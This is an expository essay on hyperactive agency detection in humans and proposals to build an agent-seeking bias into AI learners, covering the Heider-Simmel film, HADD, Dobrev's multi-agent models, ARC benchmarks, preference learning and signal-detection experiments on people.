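# Hyperactive Agency Detection and the Risks of Biasing AI Toward Agent Explanations

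## How people detect agents, and why they may see too many

A person walking through long grass hears a rustle, which may have come from the wind or a lion. Someone who concludes that it was a lion has detected an agent, and psychologists have long suspected that people detect agents too readily. They call this suspected tendency hyperactive agency detection. Scholars of religion have used it to explain belief in gods and spirits, and Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* to explain why people sense a mind in a chatbot. Some AI researchers have proposed building a similar tendency into programs that learn.

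An agent is a system whose behaviour you can predict well by supposing that it pursues goals in light of what it perceives. By this definition, a lion is an agent but the wind is not. Agency detection means judging from evidence that an agent is present or has caused something. Mistaking the sound of wind for a lion is a false alarm, and mistaking the sound of a lion for wind is a miss. Researchers agree that people detect agents quickly and from slight evidence, but they disagree about whether this detection is "hyperactive", meaning that its errors lean towards false alarms.

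### A film of moving shapes

The classic demonstration of how little evidence people need to see agency is a film about two and a half minutes long. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) animated a cardboard large triangle, small triangle and disc around a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. The large triangle comes out of the rectangle and strikes the small one repeatedly while the disc slips inside. It then goes in after the disc, which escapes when the small triangle opens the door. The large triangle chases the other two twice around the rectangle until they leave the screen, then batters the walls until they break. Heider and Simmel used words like "chases" in their own summary because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

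They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described animate beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has planned to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the men fight. The remaining woman wrote about triangles and rectangles almost to the end, then called the large triangle "he".

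Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 people, to treat the shapes as persons and asked what kind of person each was. Thirty-five described the large cardboard triangle with words such as aggressive, mean or bully. This shows that viewers agreed closely on the triangle's character, but it doesn't measure how readily people see shapes as persons unprompted, because the instructions told them to do so. A third group, of 44 people, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied widely. One viewer described Man's struggle with Fate, and another described a prisoner escaping from an executioner.

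Heider and Simmel mainly wanted to know which cues shaped viewers' interpretations. Every viewer saw the shapes pushing the door, never the reverse. The psychologists attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the door moves only when a shape is touching it, while the shapes move by themselves. Viewers also relied on timing. When the large triangle runs up to the small one and stops, and the small one sets off at the moment of contact, viewers see a blow. When the same frames run backwards, the small triangle appears to strike the large one. If the movement was ambiguous, viewers used the surrounding events to interpret it. A disc entering a rectangle could be hiding, looking for something or being pushed. Of the 14 women in the first group who explained this movement, 11 said the disc was hiding or running for shelter, because a fight was going on outside.

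Later researchers extended the finding. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this work, Ratajska and colleagues used other kinds of shape to convey rich social plots, not only fights, in clips of 13 to 23 seconds. *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* compared an ordinary screen with a virtual reality headset, and the results suggest that headset viewers formed stronger emotional connections with the shapes.

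Wilkinson and Bell (2016), in *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*, cite Heider and Simmel's 1944 film as evidence that people are strongly biased towards seeing agency when the evidence is ambiguous. The film seems too weak to support that claim, because Heider and Simmel said they were not measuring whether the responses were correct. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, add that the film-makers deliberately moved the shapes like agents, and that viewers knew the triangles were not really in love. On their reading, viewers correctly detected the experimenter's mind. The film is good evidence that motion alone can prompt a story about goals, but it doesn't show how often people mistake a rustle made by the wind for an agent.

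### From faces in clouds to a detection device

The idea that people detect too many agents came out of the study of religion. In *Faces in the Clouds*, the anthropologist Guthrie (1993) argues that gods result from people anthropomorphizing the world at large, which means attributing human traits such as intentions or feelings to non-human things. Most people think of anthropomorphism instead as something believers do to gods they already have, as when they give a god a beard or a temper.

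Guthrie thought people anthropomorphize because perception is a kind of betting. The world is ambiguous, so perceivers have to interpret it, and the interpretations most worth trying are those that would matter most if true. For humans, those usually involve other humans. Similarly, a hiker is safer mistaking a boulder for a bear than the reverse. Guthrie saw the same strategy in horses that treat blowing paper as a threat and cats that treat fluttering leaves as prey. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God because the possible gain is far greater than the possible loss. He rejected the older explanation that anthropomorphism exists mainly to comfort us, since much of it is uncomfortable. He also rejected the older view that it is simply a way of explaining the unfamiliar by what we know best, ourselves, because he doubted that we know ourselves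 any more reliably than we know other things.

Guthrie also held that knowing about the habit does not cure it. On the evening his publisher accepted the manuscript, he was walking under an umbrella in a downpour when water hit his legs from the side. He felt indignant at the unfairness before he noticed that the water was coming from a lawn sprinkler.

Justin Barrett, a psychologist, recast the idea as a claim about a specific mental mechanism. In the review *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000), he called it a "hyperactive agent detection device". He later preferred "hypersensitive", and the abbreviation HADD covers both. Barrett (2007), in *Cognitive Science of Religion*, gives the usual evolutionary argument. Other people and predatory animals were the greatest threats and opportunities our ancestors faced. Someone who mistook a rustle in the brush for an agent ran away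 needlessly, but someone who mistook a tiger for the wind was eaten. Over enough generations, jumpy people should leave more descendants than calm ones.

McKay and Whitehouse (2014), in *Religion and Morality*, place the argument within error management theory. According to this theory, where one kind of error has regularly done more harm than the other, natural selection should favour minds that make fewer of the more harmful errors, even if they make more errors in total. Failing to detect an agent may be fatal, while a false alarm does little harm, so we should have evolved to err toward false alarms.

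The evolutionary argument for a bias toward detecting agents assumes that false alarms do little harm, but an animal that fled at every rustle would struggle to eat enough. Even if the bias would have helped our ancestors survive, that doesn't show that people have it. Willard and Russell-Wilks say that almost thirty years of research have produced no compelling evidence for it.

Barrett claimed less for the device than some of his readers have. He accepted that people easily override its output and usually decide that a bump in the night was the wind. He suggested that occasionally someone fails to dismiss the impression and posits a god or ghost to explain it, or that someone who already knows of a god takes the bump as a sign. The device's function is also loosely defined. McKay and Whitehouse describe a narrow version, which finds agents in ambiguous shapes and sounds, and a broader one,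 which also attributes patterns and unexplained events to agents. The broader version covers cases where nobody sees or hears anything like an agent. Greenway and Barrett, in *Theology and the Cognitive Science of Religion*, give the example of someone who is narrowly missed by a falling tree and wonders whether an unseen agent was involved.

### A face, an agent, a goal, a mind

Discussions of HADD tend to conflate quite different judgements. Seeing a face in a cloud, or in an eroded hill on Mars, is pareidolia, the perception of a meaningful form in a random or unrelated pattern. Reinecke and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were told that images of pure noise might contain letters or faces, and reported finding them more than a third of the time. But seeing a face is different from believing that an agent is present. Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that people correct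 the impression within about a quarter of a second, and even small children know that a doll is not alive.

People can detect an agent even when it has no face. In one study that Reinecke and colleagues describe, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an experimenter talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back. When the box later turned to one side, the infants looked in that direction, as they would follow a person's gaze. Adults respond to similar cues. Wilkinson and Bell report an experiment by Johnson in which adults watched an object that was plainly a machine. They described it as wanting or looking for something if it had a face or reacted to what someone else did, but rarely if it had no face and acted at random.

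Inferring an agent's goal is a further step. Everyone who watched the 1944 film could see the disc enter the rectangle. Most thought it was seeking safety, but one woman thought it meant to lure the large triangle into a trap. On Wilkinson and Bell's account, to represent something as an agent is to suppose that it has beliefs and desires about the world. We then predict what it will do by assuming that it acts sensibly on both. They cite work by Gergely and Csibra in which 12-month-olds attributed intentions to dots, provided the dots moved rationally.

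Detecting an agent is different from anthropomorphising it. A walker who correctly hears a lion and infers that it wants food is not anthropomorphising it, but would be if he decided that it bore a grudge. People also attribute human feelings to things without a face or body, especially the weather. Guthrie used "anthropomorphism" for everything from seeing faces in clouds to attributing anger to gods, which has caused confusion since. Willard and Russell-Wilks observe that his theory concerns perception, whereas the surveys that link anthropomorphism to religious belief mostly measure whether people attribute mental states to nature or objects, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. McKay and Whitehouse likewise treat agency detection as a separate system from theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others think and want.

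According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, something needs very little of a mind to count as an agent. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. You can work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. You can work from its design, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour you set. Or you can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as rational, asking what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and looking for a good move, not by tracing currents through the chip.

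The definition of an agent by how well goals predict its behavior comes from this tradition and gives "false alarm" a workable meaning. An agent explanation accounts for data by citing something's goals, while a device explanation accounts for the same data as a mechanical response to inputs. A device explanation fully accounts for a thermostat's behavior, so saying what the thermostat "wants" adds nothing. A false alarm is an agent explanation that doesn't improve prediction. For example, believing that the weather resents them doesn't help someone forecast rain.

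### The belief and the decision

Choosing between an agent explanation and a rival under uncertainty is a matter of odds, and Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more likely you think one explanation is than the other before you see the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the first explanation were true than if the second were. Multiplying the two gives the odds you should hold after seeing the evidence.

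Suppose that in a stretch of grass, a lion causes one rustle for every 99 that the wind causes. A walker who knows this base rate starts with prior odds of 1 to 99 that a lion caused any given rustle. The walker then hears a rustle that stops when the walker stops. A lion's rustle is 11 times as likely to do this as the wind's, so the posterior odds are 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, which is a 10% chance of a lion.

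A bias can affect either the belief or the decision. Suppose a second walker starts from odds of 1 to 9 because lions seem to be everywhere. After hearing the same rustle, this walker arrives at odds of 11 to 9, a 55% chance, and runs because a lion now seems more likely than not. (Overrating the evidence instead of the prior would have a similar effect.) In the first walker, the bias affects only the decision. This walker correctly believes that there is probably no lion, but runs anyway because a 10% chance of being eaten is far too high. How likely a lion must be before running is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to ignore a real lion than to run from nothing.

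Two people sprinting look the same to an onlooker, but they will differ in what they do next. The second, who thinks there is a lion, may warn the village and start wondering what the lion wants, which the first has no reason to do.

Guthrie's talk of bets leaves it unclear which of these he meant, and so does the comparison with Pascal, whose wager uses a payoff as a reason to adopt a belief. Wilkinson and Bell favor belief, writing that people have "a strong prior probability for interpreting things in terms of agency". The evolutionary argument does not clearly support that claim. In 2010, Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson raised this problem for error management theory, arguing that if acting cautiously on an accurate belief already keeps the walker alive, something else must explain why evolution distorted the belief as well.

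## Proposals to build a learner that looks for agents

Even if people don't detect agents too readily, a machine that did might learn faster. An agent bias is any feature of a learner that makes it accept agent explanations on less evidence than it requires for device explanations. The usual reason for wanting one is that a learner can generate far more explanations of its data than it has time to check, and a goal often describes a lot of behaviour in a few words. If you know that a woman is walking home, you can predict which way she will turn at each corner. You can also predict what she will do if she finds a bridge shut, which you couldn't do from a list of the turns she took yesterday.

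### A world with an opponent in it

Dimiter Dobrev, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, wants a program that can work out the rules of a world it knows nothing about. At each step the program acts, the world moves to a new state, and the program sees only part of that state. To plan, it has to build a model of the rest. *The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems* (2012) argues that the program should look for models that contain other agents. Dobrev thinks these are simpler and easier to find than models that treat everything outside the program as a single mechanism.

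He also proves that the program could always do without the other agents. A model with agents consists of a function, World₁, that takes the current state and everyone's actions and gives the next state, plus a rule for each agent that gives its action. Now put the rules inside the function:

World₂(state, own action) = World₁(state, own action, the actions given by the other agents' rules)

The only action World₂ needs as input is the program's own, so it treats the same world as a single mechanism. The proof covers every kind of agent, because Dobrev counts any behaviour, however stupid, as a strategy and allows rules to use random numbers. If an agent acts on its memories, the state has to include them.

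Since the two models make the same predictions, no observation could favour one over the other. Dobrev is concerned with which one a program is more likely to find, and he uses tic-tac-toe as an example. The program sees one square of the board at a time. It can move its eye in four directions, place an X or start a new game, and it receives a signal when it wins, loses or makes an illegal move. Without an opponent in its model, the program has to explain why an O appears whenever it places an X, why only one appears, and why none appears once the game is over. Dobrev thinks it is simpler to suppose that someone is placing the O's and trying to beat the program.

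Assuming an opponent also makes planning easier. Chess programs traditionally use Min-Max, which assumes that you will make your best move and that your opponent will answer with the move that is worst for you. If the program plays Min-Max against the world as a whole, it has to consider every movement of its eye. Dobrev estimates that each move on the board takes about ten steps, and with six possible actions at each step, that allows about 60 million sequences. If the program assumes another player instead, it can skip the eye movements and compare at most nine squares. It must still determine whether that player is a friend or a foe. Dobrev would have it start by assuming a friend, and he expects it to revise that estimate quickly if the player is hostile.

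The proof undercuts Dobrev's claim that the model without agents is usually much more complex. Once you have the complete rule by which the opponent plays, copying it into the world function adds almost nothing to the model's length. The agent model is shorter only if it replaces the rule with a goal, so that the program predicts the opponent's replies by computing which would hurt the learner most. This works against a good player, but it predicts badly when the opponent always fills the first empty square, a rule that takes only one line to write.

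Dobrev would treat something as an agent only if its behaviour is complex and hard to predict. He sees no need to treat a vacuum cleaner as one, because its behaviour is so easy to predict, but the weather would meet his test even though it isn't an agent.

### The god of suntan

Dobrev is willing to explain even the weather by an agent. In his example, a sunbather can believe either that clouds appear by themselves or that somebody, "the god of suntan", puts them there. A sunbather who thinks the clouds are random can do nothing about them, but one who believes in the god can bring gifts. Dobrev says it doesn't matter whether the god exists, only whether the gifts bring more sunny days. He expects that they "will hardly help, but most probably will not do any harm".

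Eight years later, Dobrev (2020), in *Language for Description of Worlds*, turned the example into advice. People, he says, see a perpetrator behind every event, whether a person, an animal or a deity, and "AI should behave as people do and look for agents everywhere". Willard and Russell-Wilks would dispute this claim about people. Dobrev wants the AI to work out whether each agent it finds is a friend or a foe, smart or stupid, grateful or revengeful. It should then find out what the agent wants and offer it in exchange for some benefit, as you might give a dog a bone and hope that it won't bite. Dobrev accepts that some of these agents will be fictitious and doesn't mind, provided that the description of the world built on them works.

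*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives this attitude some support. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that calling a system goal-directed only indicates how well a formal model fits it. Even if that is right, some models fit better than others, so an agent explanation can still be a false alarm.

Dobrev's own variants of tic-tac-toe count against his claim that fictitious agents do no harm. In a four-player version, the right way to plan depends on how the other players behave. The program should expect a foe to choose the move that is worst for it and an ally to choose the best. If a player moves at random, the program should average over that player's possible moves. A program that mistakes a random player for a foe will therefore plan for the worst move when it should plan for the average.

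The same mistake can lead to worse choices on holiday. Suppose a day on the beach is worth 10 points in sunshine and 0 under cloud, while a day in a café is worth 3 in any weather. If clouds come at random on half of all days, the beach is worth 5 points on average, so the holidaymaker should go there. Someone who believes a hostile god controls the weather expects clouds, values the beach at 0 and chooses the café, losing an average of 2 points a day. Belief in a friendly god can also lead to the worse choice. If clouds come on 80% of days, the beach averages only 2 points, but the believer expects sunshine and goes anyway, losing an average of 1 point a day.

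A holidaymaker who stays in a café because they believe a god sends clouds to ruin their beach days may never discover the mistake. Sunshine isn't evidence against the belief, because such a god would have no reason to send clouds while the holidaymaker was indoors. They could test the belief only by going to the beach, which they avoid because they expect clouds.

Gifts are easier to test. A learner could compare days with and without them, as Dobrev's own standard requires, and would soon stop giving them. But his advice to classify agents as grateful or revengeful makes this harder, because if clouds follow a gift, the learner can conclude that the gift was too small or that the god is still angry about last week. In his 2012 paper, Dobrev also imagines a case of harm, in which a prisoner alone in a tower decides that an object is looking at him askance and breaks it.

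Some fictitious agents are harmless. *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition* (Dobrev, 2022) treats chance as an extra agent that plays at random. A program that models clouds this way will consider how they behave on average and go to the beach. Treating the clouds as an agent is harmless here because the harm comes from acting on a goal that isn't there, and the program hasn't given the clouds a goal.

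Nobody has yet shown that an agent-seeking learner of Dobrev's kind would learn faster. In his 2020 paper, he described a chess world in 24 small modules, which is far more compact than a table of some 10⁴⁵ board positions. But he wrote the description by hand, for a single player who moves both colours, and then discussed how to add an opponent. He left getting a program to discover such a description for future work. In 2022 he argued that a language that includes friends and foes would make a program far more efficient in any world that contains a foe. He offered no experiment, and he says that the programs in that paper are too slow to use unless the world is extremely simple or the computer is infinitely fast.

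### Starting with some knowledge of goals

A learner can know what goals are without looking for them everywhere. Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed something like this in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that infants have "start-up software" that makes later learning quick, and that machines need it too. It includes intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects persist, and intuitive psychology, the expectation that other agents have goals and pursue them sensibly. In their example, the video game *Frostbite*, someone who watches an expert avoid the birds can infer that birds are dangerous, while a learner that saw only moving pixels would have to find this out by losing lives.

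François Chollet, an AI researcher, arrived at a similar list while working out how to test intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he introduced ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure how efficiently a person or machine picks up new skills. Such a comparison is unfair if one side starts out knowing more, so Chollet listed the knowledge he assumed every test-taker would have. He based the list on psychologists' theory of core knowledge. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), Spelke and Kinzler described core systems for objects, actions, numbers and space, and considered a fifth for social cognition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four.

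One item on the list is agentness, the knowledge that some objects are agents that pursue goals. Chollet calls this knowledge a prior. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that AI researchers often use "prior" for any knowledge that a system brings to a task. Chollet's agentness prior doesn't specify the odds that an agent is present. A learner that has it can understand a chase, but is not necessarily more likely to interpret what it sees as one. The prior is therefore not an agent bias in itself, although a designer could turn it into one by making the learner try agent explanations first and check them less.

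Machines have recently become very good at these tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest version, a set of games played on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the aim using only core knowledge, including agentness. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a similar adapter. On the older, static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the year's competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous winner.

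Benchmark scores suggest that a system can succeed without a purpose-built agent detector, though scores for whole benchmarks don't isolate how well a system tells an agent from a device. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a general-purpose language model. The system tried short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and those it had ruled out. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) instead describes a solver without neural networks that uses pattern-matchers for core knowledge to guide its search. It scored only 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though each puzzle cost a few thousandths of a cent.

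Other researchers test intuitive psychology directly, with methods they borrow from the study of infants. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, ask whether a program expects what a one-year-old expects of an agent. The program sees eight short scenes of an agent's behaviour and then a test scene, which may be plausible or implausible given the others. It passes if it can tell which is which. The scenes cover five expectations:

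- An agent takes an efficient route to its goal, unless the evidence suggests otherwise.
- It goes on preferring the objects it has sought before.
- Different agents can prefer different objects.
- An agent goes for a goal it can reach over one it can't.
- It will take an intermediate step to get what it is after.

The 2021 deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tried did not reason like infants, but their failure is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) built a theory of mind into the model from the start, as Lake and his co-authors had recommended. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts classic experiments on children to test small language models trained on the kind of language that young children hear. Such models could help settle how much intuitive psychology a learner can pick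 up from ordinary talk and how much a designer has to supply.

A high score on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark would not show that a program detects agents well, because all five kinds of scene contain an agent and the program only has to judge what the agent will do. A learner that often saw agents where there were none would not lose marks for it. To catch these false alarms, a test would also need scenes in which something moves but no agent is present.

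*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a method that leaves more open whether behavior needs an agent explanation. ROTE explains what another character does by writing a short program that would do the same. If the character follows a script, ROTE can write a machine with a few fixed states, such as one that picks up a block once it reaches one. This is a device explanation. If the character is pursuing a goal, such as moving an item to another room, ROTE can write a decision-maker with that goal, which is an agent explanation. The same prompts and settings can produce either kind.

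### Learners that take a person for granted

Many learning methods skip the question of whether an agent is there, because their designers already know the answer. In preference learning, a program infers what people want from what they choose. One common formula gives every option a score, r, and supposes that

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If someone picks tea over coffee nine times in ten, the scores must differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the program concludes that this person prefers tea. Now replace the person with a vending machine that has a sticky button and dispenses tea nine times in ten. The program will credit the machine with the same preference at the same strength, because the formula has no way to return the answer that nobody is choosing. This is harmless as long as there really is a person making the choices. (Even then, the choices reveal preferences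 only if the designer assumes something about how rationally the person chooses.)

The question arises again if the program has to find the person first. One alignment proposal, adapted from Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, concerns a future AI with a learned world model and a separate planner that searches for actions to maximise some goal. The proposal is to find one particular human, the operator, inside the world model, infer what the operator wants, and give that to the planner as its goal. The engineers would therefore need a test to pick out the agents from everything represented in the model.

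The proposed test looks for goals that a candidate pursues unusually well. Take some part of the world model, suppose that it has a certain goal, and ask what fraction of randomly chosen policies would serve that goal at least as well. If the answer is one in 1,000, the candidate scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of intelligence relative to that goal. The test also penalises complicated goals, so that

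weight of a goal ∝ 2^(bits of intelligence − bits needed to state the goal)

A goal that takes ten more bits to state gets the same weight only if it makes the candidate's behaviour look about 1,000 times more exceptional. Without this penalty on longer goals, everything would count as an agent, because even a rock perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what that rock does.

The formula favours reading behaviour as the competent pursuit of a simple goal, which is a kind of agent bias. The bias is there because people make mistakes, and a method that took every mistake as deliberate would infer very strange goals. The proposal would also give less weight to explanations that require implausibly high intelligence, since the operator is human. The method has been tried on a toy problem with very few policies and goals. The proposal doesn't yet have a way to list the candidates in a large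 neural network, because nobody can say where one computation ends and the next begins. Mistaking some other computation for the operator would also do far more harm than offering a gift to an imaginary god, because a powerful planner would start working towards a goal that no person has.

### Designed and absorbed bias

Dobrev's learner and the operator test both have designed biases, which someone chose for a reason. An engineer can find and adjust a designed bias. For example, if a program starts with prior odds of 1 to 9 that a lion caused a rustle, the engineer can change them to 1 to 99 and run the program again.

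A language model can also absorb an agent bias that nobody chose. It learns by predicting text, and people write that the storm spared their village or that the printer hates them. Even true stories could produce the bias, because people don't choose their stories to match the base rate. If a hundred walkers hear a rustle and one of them meets a lion, that one is the most likely to write about it, so a model trained on such stories could learn that rustles usually mean lions. But the training text also includes weather reports, repair manuals and arguments against superstition, so the direction and size of a particular model's bias have to be measured.

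The ARC Prize Foundation found a clear case of a model learning something from its training data that nobody had planned to teach it. The Foundation gave puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or the colour that each number stands for. The model still referred to the right colours in its reasoning, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. A model could pick up a habit of explaining events by someone's intentions in the same way, and that habit would be harder to spot than a colour code.

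One system can have both a designed bias and a learned one. ROTE allows by design for scripts as well as goals. But a language model writes the candidate programs, so how often it proposes a goal may depend on its training, and an engineer could not discover that by reading ROTE's code.

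## What experiments on people have found

Dobrev wants AI to look for agents everywhere because he thinks people do. Psychologists have tested this by showing people dots, noise or fog and counting how often they report somebody who isn't there. People often do, either because they tend to assume an agent is present whatever the situation, or because they see agents mainly where they already expect some. A designer who wants to copy the human bias needs to know which explanation is right.

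### Sensitivity and response bias

A count of false alarms can't settle this. Someone may report walkers who aren't there because they can't tell a walker from scattered dots, or because they say "yes" on slight evidence. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates the two. Researchers show some displays with an agent and some without. The hit rate is the share of agents that an observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty displays in which they report one anyway. Two measures follow:

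d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well an observer can tell displays with an agent from displays without one. Response bias, c, measures the observer's leaning towards answering "agent" or "no agent". It is zero if they miss agents at the same rate as they raise false alarms, negative if they lean towards "agent", and positive if they lean towards "no agent".

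Suppose Ann and Ben each watch 100 displays with a walker and 100 without. Ann finds 84 of the walkers and reports a walker in 16 of the displays without one, so her d′ is about 2 and her c is 0. Ben finds 93 and reports a walker in 31 of the displays without one, so his d′ is also about 2, but his c is about −0.5. Ben is as good as Ann at telling walkers from scattered dots, but he says "yes" more readily. He misses fewer walkers than she does (7 rather than 16) but makes more mistakes in total (38 rather than 32).

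If people have a hyperactive agency detection device, they should resemble Ben, and increasingly so as the evidence gets worse. Even if they did, c wouldn't show whether Ben sees extra walkers or just says "yes" when he is unsure.

### Telling people what to expect

Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested the effect of expectation with a figure made of 12 white dots placed at a walker's joints. People easily recognise such a figure when it moves. Each of 74 participants watched 160 two-second clips. Half showed the walker, and the rest showed the same moving dots scattered across the screen. The researchers hid both kinds among 24, 48, 96 or 192 extra moving dots.

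The researchers told one randomly chosen group that each clip had a 75% chance of containing a walker, and told the other group 25%. They also put more walkers in the first group's practice clips. The group that expected more walkers said "yes" more readily at every level of noise. The gap between the groups' response biases grew with the noise, measuring 0.79, 0.83, 1.38 and 1.55 standard deviations from the lowest level to the highest. People who expected few walkers missed more of the real ones.

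But people became more inclined to say "no" as the noise increased, whichever figure they had heard. A device that errs towards agents when the evidence is ambiguous should have made them more inclined to say "yes". Szymanek and colleagues regard this as strong evidence against HADD, and it does count against the usual version, in which ambiguity triggers the device.

Participants in such experiments may give the answers they think the researchers want. The 26 people who guessed the study's purpose before the halfway point could most easily have done that, but the stated percentage had almost no effect on their answers (a gap of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.04 for everyone else). They may have stopped believing the percentage. This was an exploratory comparison of small groups, but it suggests that a stated base rate changes people's answers only if they believe it.

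A more serious problem is that people may have been guessing when the noise was highest. Someone who can't tell what a clip shows, but believes that 75% of clips contain a walker, should say "yes" without seeing one. The experiment had no group who knew that the true figure was 50%. Such a group would have shown how people answer without a misleading expectation. The experiment shows that expectation changes people's answers, but not how much it changes what they see.

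### Fog, noise and a helmet

Marc Andersen and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in virtual reality. As Reinecke and colleagues describe the experiment, participants walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings, after hearing that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%. The forest was empty, but people still reported beings, and they reported more in mist than in clear air. What they had heard beforehand had the largest effect.

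Expectation also complicates the experiments in which people find faces in pure noise. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) cites false-detection rates as high as 30–40%, but these rates alone don't show that people have a hyperactive agency detector. The participants in Reinecke and colleagues' example had been told what they might find, and they also found letters, which a bias towards agents can't explain. And if none of the images contains a real face, there is no hit rate, so researchers can't calculate d′ or c.

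People can also feel a presence because they expect to. Andersen (2019), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, describes the "God helmet", which applies weak magnetic fields to the sides of the head. Its developer, Michael Persinger, claimed that it could make 80% of people sense a presence. Pehr Granqvist and colleagues borrowed the equipment and ran a trial in which neither participants nor experimenters knew whether the field was on. The field made no difference. Some people reported unusual experiences with the field on and some with it off, and scores on a suggestibility test predicted who would.

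### Believers and sceptics

If false alarms help to produce belief in ghosts and gods, we might expect people who have more of them to believe more. The best-known evidence for this comes from the psychologist Michiel van Elk's *Paranormal believers are more prone to illusory agency detection than skeptics* (2013), in which believers and sceptics looked for walkers in dot displays. Believers were less sensitive than sceptics because they said "yes" more often when no walker was present. Maij and colleagues put the effect at d = 0.77, which is fairly large. But according to Andersen, it appeared only at low and intermediate noise, not at high noise, where an oversensitive detector should have had the most opportunity for false alarms.

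Believers may say "yes" more readily to anything. In *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, van Elk tested this at a paranormal fair by asking visitors whether a degraded picture showed a face or a house. Both answers name something, so a general readiness to say "yes" can't favour either. The believers showed no bias towards faces and performed at chance on the ambiguous pictures. The sceptics were biased towards houses and mistook faces for them.

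Larger samples give some support to a link between paranormal belief and seeing patterns in general. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, tested 723 people. Those with stronger paranormal beliefs were worse at telling patterns from noise and more inclined to say they saw a pattern, but other sources of variation mattered more. *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function*, a systematic review, describes the findings of seven studies with very noisy images as inconsistent.

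Van Elk and colleagues also tried to trigger the bias by making people think of supernatural agents. In five experiments, they showed participants words for supernatural agents, humans or animals before the test images. Andersen reports that words for humans made it easier to detect agents, but words for supernatural agents had no general effect. Religious participants responded differently from others in three of the five experiments. Overall, more noise did not produce a general bias towards detecting agents.

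Other attempts to connect belief with false alarms have mostly failed. In the 2026 walker experiment, scores on a scale of supernatural belief did not by themselves predict response bias. Maij and colleagues found no connection in a combined analysis of 130 people. In a virtual-reality study, Tratner and colleagues found a connection with belief in feng shui but not with belief in ghosts or Bigfoot, according to PsyPost's *VR study shows how easy it is to get people to incorrectly think they're in the presence of another being* (2020). Tratner suggested that believers in feng shui may be more prone to faulty reasoning about causes, and so attribute sounds and movements to an agent. Many of the samples contained few strong believers, which makes a real connection harder to find.

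The evidence is different for paranoia. In *Paranoid and teleological thinking give rise to distinct social hallucinations in vision*, Castiello and colleagues (2024) showed participants displays of moving discs, in which one disc sometimes chased another. People who scored higher for paranoia more often saw a chase when there was none, as did people inclined to see purpose in events. When asked to pick out the discs involved in a chase, paranoid participants had trouble finding the one being chased, while those inclined to see purpose had trouble finding the chaser. A single bias towards answering "yes" doesn't explain this difference. The study is evidence that some people over-detect agents, but it doesn't show that people in general do.

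### Fear

The evolutionary argument for HADD is based on the danger of predators, and Barrett predicted that the device would become more sensitive under threat. Maij and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 233 participants. They frightened people with pictures of snakes and guns, dissonant music by Penderecki, or a walk through a dark virtual basement. Participants then had to find walking figures made of moving dots, pick out voices from white noise, or say whether shapes were moving intentionally. None of the threats made participants more likely to report an agent.

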